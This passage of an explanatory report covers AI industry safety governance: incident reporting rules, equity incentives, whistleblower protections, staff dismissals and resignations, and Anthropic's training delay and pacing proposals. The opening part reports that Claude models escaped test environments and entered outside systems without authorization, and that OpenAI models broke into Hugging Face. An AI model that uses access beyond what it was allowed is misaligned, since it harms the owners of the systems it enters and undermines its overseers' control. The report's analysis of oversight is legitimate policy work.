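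A report under that law would not have gone to Australia either. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can keep the details confidential and has no duty to warn a victim abroad. Data breach laws usually require the organization that held the data to notify those affected, but it cannot do so if it has not detected the break-in.

The European rule covers more kinds of harm, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it was written to protect people in the EU, and the argument about research could apply here too. Under a rule that fitted this case, the reporting deadline would run from when a developer learns that its model has entered someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer would have to tell the system's owner first.

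The White House Accord comes closer to describing the problem, since its first layer is meant to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to a series of disclosures by three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's covered four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorization, and Meta's covered a similar testing incident. But under the accord's four layers, reports go to a company's own board, and no one is required to tell the victim.

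## Pay, resources and protection for people who raise concerns

Regulators, directors and outside evaluators often need an employee to tell them where to look. That employee may own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed, work on a team that management can dissolve, and risk losing their job by speaking up.

### How pay pushes staff toward release

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. Suppose an engineer who owns $4 million of stock must advise whether to release a model. A delay would lower the share price by 5%, costing the engineer $200,000. A release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, an expected loss of $40,000. An engineer who considered only their own money, and not the harm to other people, would recommend release unless the chance of disaster was above 5%.

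A bonus for launching on time strengthens the incentive, because the engineer receives it within months and usually keeps it even if the model later causes harm. Promotions can work the same way, because managers can see a launch but not an accident that a cautious reviewer prevented. A launch target can also limit safety work, as it did in 2024, when OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week.

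Owning shares can encourage some caution, since a scandal would lower their price. But it does little to prevent rare disasters, because most of the people who take the risk will sell their shares before anything goes wrong.

### What a safety-first company would change

Banks faced a similar problem with traders. European rules now require banks to pay risk staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how much the business they oversee earns. Large banks must also defer part of senior staff's bonuses for several years so that they can withhold the money if a deal goes bad.

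An AI company could likewise pay its safety reviewers for finding real problems, and hold back launch bonuses until a model had been in use for a year. But if staff lost their bonuses whenever an incident came to light, they would have a reason to hide incidents, so the company should penalize staff for concealing problems, not for reporting them.

The table lists four changes that would weaken the pressure to release, with the closest known example of each.

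| Change | Closest known example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that does not depend on launches | Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of senior executives' pay on security | No known rule of this kind for the people who approve models at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Decision-makers without shares | Anthropic's trustees | The trustees do not make release decisions |
| A protected share of money and computing power for safety | OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year |
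| Safety leads who report outside product management | OpenAI's leads for separate dangers report to its head of safety | No known protection from dismissal for the head of safety |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Dario Amodei make the company's release decisions. Amodei's roughly 240 million shares were worth almost $20 billion at the listing price of $83, so a 5% drop in the share price would have cost him about $1 billion on paper.

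Taking away one executive's shares would not solve the problem. OpenAI gave Sam Altman no shares in its 2025 restructuring, but he still runs a company that needs investors' money and competes for staff who do own shares. A ban on equity would also make safety jobs harder to fill, since rivals could offer stock worth millions. A company could reduce this difficulty by letting safety officers exchange their shares for a diversified fund when they take the job, so that they keep their wealth but have much less to lose from a delay.

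### The founders' pledge and the public benefit fund

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

At the listing price, a founder who gave away 80% of $20 billion in shares would keep $4 billion. A 5% fall would then cost that founder $200 million instead of $1 billion. The personal incentive is smaller but still far larger than the engineer's.

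Donating may not weaken a founder's wish for a high share price either. If Amodei cares about the causes he plans to fund, the same 5% fall before he gave the shares away would cost those causes $800 million. He could come to see a fast release as charitable. The founders would also keep their voting control.

The public benefit fund has the same limitation. The founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, so 5% would have been worth very roughly $70 billion at the listing price. That could pay for a lot of good work, but the fund's wealth would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, as the OpenAI Foundation's does with OpenAI's, and employees would still hold their own stock.

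The pledges would change incentives more if the founders transferred their shares now to charities that sold them on a fixed schedule. Once a charity had sold its shares, neither it nor the founder would gain from a higher price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The pledges affect what the founders do with their own money but do not require Anthropic to give up any revenue.

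### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to train test models and run experiments on them, and they compete for it with teams that build products. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

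According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Fortune had reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The promise was weaker than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then. The team would be due 20 units over four years, an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI was using 300 units a year by 2024, the team's share would be only 1.7%. OpenAI could have kept to the wording while giving the team a very small share of its current computing power, but that would not explain why leaders kept refusing the team's requests.

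A stronger promise would specify a share of current computing capacity, include modern chips, and let the safety team decide how to use them. The company would also publish the figures, so that outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise without relying on leaks.

OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In October 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

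### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, OpenAI gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. The company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

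OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts the work is divided by subject, so part of the dispute is about whether a team still exists once its members work in separate groups. This division could mean that nobody considers dangers that span several groups. If a model can plan a cyberattack and also speed up its own development, two specialists might each be slightly concerned without anyone recognizing how serious the combination is. Jain could assess the combined danger if all the specialists really do report to her.

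The team also lost its leader when Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the effects of AI that improves itself, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report. The article also reports that OpenAI's ethics lead, chief futurist and previous head of safety had all left recently. Specialists can keep working through such changes, but a new safety lead will find it harder to oppose a launch date.

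### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI used the exit agreements that Saunders described, in which departing employees promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

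After journalists published the terms, OpenAI removed them from its exit papers and released most former staff from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, since few would risk most of their savings by speaking out.

A private company also has power over its staff because they can usually sell their shares only when it allows them to. A stock market listing weakens this power because, once any initial ban on selling has ended, a former Anthropic employee can sell shares to the public without the company's help.

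Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to promise four things:

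- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away financial benefits
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried the signatories came from acts that were legal.

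### Reporting a concern inside Anthropic

Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. Version 2.2 of the scaling policy set out the basic process. Suppose an engineer finds that colleagues skipped a required test before a release:

1. The engineer tells the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if they prefer.
2. If the complaint is about that officer, it goes to one or more members of the board instead.
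3. Anthropic investigates.
4. If the complaint is right, the company corrects the problem in proportion to its seriousness and keeps a record.
5. The officer regularly tells the board about serious cases and general trends.

Anthropic is not allowed to retaliate against an engineer for reporting a concern. The company says that in February 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could be especially useful because an engineer who is unsure about a rule may not want to accuse colleagues of breaking it.

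The process covers breaches of the policy, and Anthropic removed many of the policy's firm requirements in the same month. If an engineer complained today that Anthropic was training a powerful model without protection against foreign governments, the complaint might be correct, but the company could reply that it had never promised that protection and so had not breached the policy.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's two roles can conflict, because the officer helps decide whether a model can go ahead and then receives complaints about whether the company followed its rules. Sending complaints about the officer to the board helps, but a complaint about a rushed release may not name anyone, so it could still go to the officer who helped make the decision. There is no publicly known case of the process changing a release.

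### What the law protects

California's SB 53 made some of these protections mandatory from January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It also bans contracts that forbid such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

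Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief their directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This high standard of proof helps employees who rarely have access to the company's internal discussions.

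The law has three large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a danger may have no protection. It protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many serious harms.

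A case from January 2026, the law's first month, illustrates the last gap. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Even if she could prove retaliation, harm to children from a chatbot would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have to rely on other employment laws.

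In August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower law began protecting people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. That month, Sayidali and colleagues were urging the US Congress to widen the proposals before it. One of those proposals, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report dangers to public safety even when no law forbids the danger.

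### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and program manager Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating from outside. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of mishandling sensitive information.

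The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and that he never shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

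According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said it had acted after a thorough investigation.

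Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. A company has to protect secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former employees. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and an employee cannot do that job safely if the limits are unclear and they can be fired for crossing them. SB 53 would probably not protect conversations with METR, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

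The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in mid-November the company announced METR as one of its four embedded evaluators. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check, because people who say nothing may be frightened or may have nothing to report.

OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by having a board committee review any dismissal of someone investigating an incident. The committee could examine confidential evidence without publishing it. The review would also protect the company from false accusations of retaliation.

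### Resignation as a check

Resigning gives an employee more freedom to speak and can attract attention that an internal complaint would not. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior figures publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page letter. Their reasons varied, and none of the departures is known to have changed a release.

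Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that September had a much larger effect. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry and said that neither company was acting responsibly.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

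Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Although this was his personal view, it suggests that some senior staff at Anthropic can criticize its position publicly and keep their jobs, which is worth more than a written promise of an open culture. But his reply did not commit Anthropic to doing anything differently.

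David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies needed the rigor of nuclear power plants, and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

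Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as models became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The method suits products that a company can repair after the first complaint, but not products whose first serious fault could be a catastrophe.

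OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That is compatible with Robinson's criticism, since a company can improve after every failure and still fail again on a larger scale.

California's attorney general later made a similar accusation in court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, blames OpenAI's internal culture for the Hugging Face attack and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the case goes to trial, current and former staff may have to testify under oath, and a confidentiality agreement would be a much weaker reason for silence.

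Resignations can seriously weaken safety inside the company. Suppose 8 people on a team of 20 are worried about a release, and 4 of them resign. The worried share of the team falls from 40% to 25%, and the next dissenter has fewer allies. Kokotajlo described a related problem to Fortune (2024), a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what they could publish. Yoshua Bengio has nonetheless urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

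Whether a researcher should stay at a company depends mostly on their power there. They may do more good inside if they can block a release or if their objections reach the board. But if management ignores their reports, staying gives the company an unearned reputation for caution.

### When staff act together

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed that staff can defeat a board in days if nearly all of them threaten to leave. Employees have rarely used that power for safety. The best precedent is probably from 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The contract was small for Google, so giving it up was much cheaper than canceling a leading AI model would be.

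On July 28, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. After their dismissal, Wang and her two colleagues wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders that the open letter's central term had come from her.

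The July letter lacked almost everything that had made the 2023 revolt effective. Its signatories worked at several companies, so they were a smaller share of the staff at each one. They made their request to a government and did not threaten to stop work if their employers carried on. They also had no job offer like the one Microsoft made in 2023, and a slowdown could cost them money.

An employer could therefore welcome the letter without changing anything. But the letter made it harder for a company to dismiss concern about the pace of AI development as the view of outsiders who did not understand the technology. In September, several chief executives backed calls for a slowdown. The letter may have contributed, but by then they were also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and questions from lawmakers.

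Staff could put more pressure on a company with a narrower demand. For instance, the people needed for a release could agree in advance not to work on it until an outside evaluator had reviewed the safety case. A few dozen specialists might be enough, because a company could not replace them within weeks. They would risk their jobs and shares, and SB 53 protects people who report a danger but not those who refuse to work on a release.

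## Slowing down or stopping

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met the conditions. If OpenAI's leaders thought Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, they could still decline to help by deciding that Anthropic was too careless, that its values were different, or that OpenAI would get there first. "Assisting" could also mean anything from sharing research to handing over staff and computing power.

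OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap ended in 2025. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. The company now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious problems before going further.

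OpenAI still had the charter on its website that June and is not known to have withdrawn the promise, so the promise arguably still stands. But there is no public record of the company invoking it, and outsiders have no clear way to enforce it.

### What a company needs before it can slow down

A company needs a trigger for slowing or stopping that is exact enough for staff to recognize, and someone with the authority to act on it over colleagues' objections. OpenAI's safety framework still has such a trigger in its Critical level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so a slowdown there depends mostly on its leaders' decisions.

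The company also needs enough money to last through the delay. It pays for reserved computing power whether or not it trains a model, and some of its contracts may reward growth, like the Google funding tied to Anthropic's revenue. If it runs short of cash, it may have to resume work before it has made anything safer.

A company that slows down also needs a plan for using the time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer moves computing power from capability research to safety research, dangerous models arrive later and safety researchers have longer to prepare, but the world also spends longer exposed at each level of capability. If it takes the computing power from customers instead, they lose some service, but dangerous models arrive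 on the same dates.

In the model's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by no more than one percentage point. The exact figures depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce results, which nobody has measured. But they suggest that a company could reduce the risk a lot by moving resources to safety without delaying anything, and that a delay without such a move may achieve little.

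### Anthropic's three measures

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced three ways in which the company was slowing down.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November until at least January | Other research, and sales of current models | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
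| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | When Anthropic has good enough filters against misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve future models | Research with older models | 14 days after training each model |

The six weeks apply to training and the release pause has no end date, though some news coverage combined these first two measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found its filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models required. The company had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction covers the danger from internal use, which a pause in public releases would not.

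Anthropic delayed training so it could better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of others had already moved indefinitely. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because they continue after January and take people away from making models more capable.

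Anthropic's management can end all three measures without publishing a new policy, because none of them appears in the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that was current in early December. Amodei hopes to formalize them over time. He has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it has not made enough progress by January, but he did not publish a standard for "enough".

One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. METR's embedded evaluators are better placed to check. They could compare the delay with the company's earlier training schedule, see how it used the computing power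 it had set aside, and publish what they found, subject to Anthropic's redactions.

#### The market's reaction

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, to $98.85 in early trading, after falling below the $83 listing price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise since the previous close added about $1.8 billion to the paper value of Amodei's own shares.

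Investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that Anthropic was secure enough to wait, or that it was less likely to have an expensive accident. They may also have been reacting to rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend and the company had not confirmed. We can't tell from one morning's trading how much each of these mattered. But the delay did not immediately cost shareholders money, so Anthropic has yet to show what it would do if a safety measure lowered its share price.

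### Why six weeks may become three days

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

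The estimate is so low because research continues while pretraining is on hold. Staff can find more efficient algorithms and improve existing models through post-training, the later training that teaches a pretrained model to reason and carry out tasks. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply what they have learned in the meantime.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this stock of unused progress an "overhang", which could let a company return close to its original path once it resumes. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research. If so, delaying pretraining would not prevent the most dangerous step.

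A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures model shows how a delayed run can partly catch up. Suppose pretraining takes 90 days, and better chips and algorithms together increase effective computing power 9× a year, as in Anthropic's own example of a normal year. Effective computing power then grows about 1.29× in six weeks, so a run that starts six weeks late can reach the same level in 70 days, and the model arrives 22 days late instead of 42.

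If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimated it was at Anthropic, effective computing power grows 81× a year, or about 1.66× in six weeks. The run then takes 54 days, and the model is only six days late. The effect on dangerous capabilities would be even smaller if they also depend on research that never stopped.

This reasoning also applies to the commercial cost. If Anthropic can make up most of the six weeks, it gives up much less of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests. Transferring more than 100 staff could make the real delay longer, because some of them would have done the research that lets the company catch up.

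A waiting period has a more lasting effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland's team estimates that if developers observed the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions. The AI Futures Project wants much stronger measures, so a low estimate of the effect of Anthropic's measures supports its case, but it called the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

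### What a six-month halt would cost

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), not money spent on running the business.

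These figures imply operating costs of about $17.6 billion a quarter. The table uses them to estimate the loss from a two-quarter halt in which Anthropic would neither train nor release new models. The estimate assumes that each dollar of operating loss uses up a dollar of cash, that the company has not spent the money from its listing, and that it raises no more. It excludes spending on buildings and equipment that does not count as an operating cost.

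| Revenue and costs in each quarter of the halt | Loss over six months | Share of the $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the third-quarter level | $1.1 billion | 1% |
| Revenue falls by a quarter; costs stay the same | $9.6 billion | 12% |
| Revenue falls by a quarter; costs rise by 47% | $26.1 billion | 32% |
| Anthropic withdraws all its models and earns nothing; costs rise by 47% | $51.6 billion | 64% |

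The 47% is Anthropic's revenue growth over the previous quarter. Costs might rise that much if the company had already signed contracts for the computing power it expected to need. Even in the worst of these cases, Anthropic could pay for a six-month halt with the money from its listing.

The company would give up more than the loss recorded in its accounts. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 47% a quarter, holding it at $17 billion for two quarters would cost the company about $28 billion in revenue. That figure is probably too high, because growth had already slowed to 47% from 144% the quarter before.

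A much longer halt would be harder because Anthropic has committed to roughly $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If we assume it pays this evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $22.4 billion a quarter, which is more than its third-quarter revenue even without counting staff pay. Anthropic can therefore afford these commitments only if it keeps growing or raises more money. A company that wanted to be free to stop for years would need contracts that let it postpone or cancel deliveries of computing power.

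Halting research could also bring in money. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so using research computers to serve customers might save it money at first. Whether those customers stayed would depend on how quickly rivals released something better.

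According to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), OpenAI has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 over AI safety concerns. Staying private spares the company quarterly pressure from public shareholders, but it also leaves it without a cash reserve that would help it survive a long halt.

### Rules for slowing the whole industry

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, the company had also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

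Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would apply to all frontier developers:

- They would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make this period much longer.
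- The government would control the pace of development more directly, either by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking models that pass set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The government could also stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would give someone outside the company the power to halt a model, a power that Anthropic's trust and embedded evaluators lack.

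#### Would the waiting period be long enough?

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to test whether a waiting period would provide that much time. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

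The AI Futures Project's other estimates for the waiting period are also under a year. For the 60-to-90-day rule, the project generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
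| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About 1 year to a runaway acceleration in AI progress |

Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably still be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

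Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to build safer ones. A cap would limit careful and careless companies equally. But Lifland expects decisions about whether safeguards are adequate to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. An auditor can measure a company's use of computing power, whereas the company can argue endlessly about its safety case. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a cap is about as good as a long waiting period or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two.

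OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that scored better than a set level until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could game it. As an extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

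#### Is this regulatory capture?

Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. The charge has some force. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and staff who write risk assessments, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a smaller competitor. If the government blocked new models above a certain level, it could also protect the companies that had already reached it.

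But the waiting period would mostly restrain whichever company had the strongest model, while rivals caught up. Amodei also opposes two protections an established company might want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should generally let states pass stricter ones, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and barring people with a financial stake from deciding which models to block. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide on pauses.

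#### Can the United States afford it?

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage becomes more useful as AI does more of the research, since more computing power can then run more AI researchers. The advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed.

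Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. In July, the same month as the open letter from AI company employees, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

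### Should a safety-first company build AGI at all?

Many critics think no company can put safety first while building AGI under present conditions. In their view, release gates and embedded evaluators make a dangerous project somewhat less dangerous, but a company that put safety first would not have started it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

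Statements by Anthropic's own staff support this objection. Amodei, for example, has estimated at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, and Evan Hubinger has admitted that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Most people who would bear that risk never agreed to it. Under William Saunders' standard, which requires overwhelming evidence of net benefit, no frontier developer should be going ahead.

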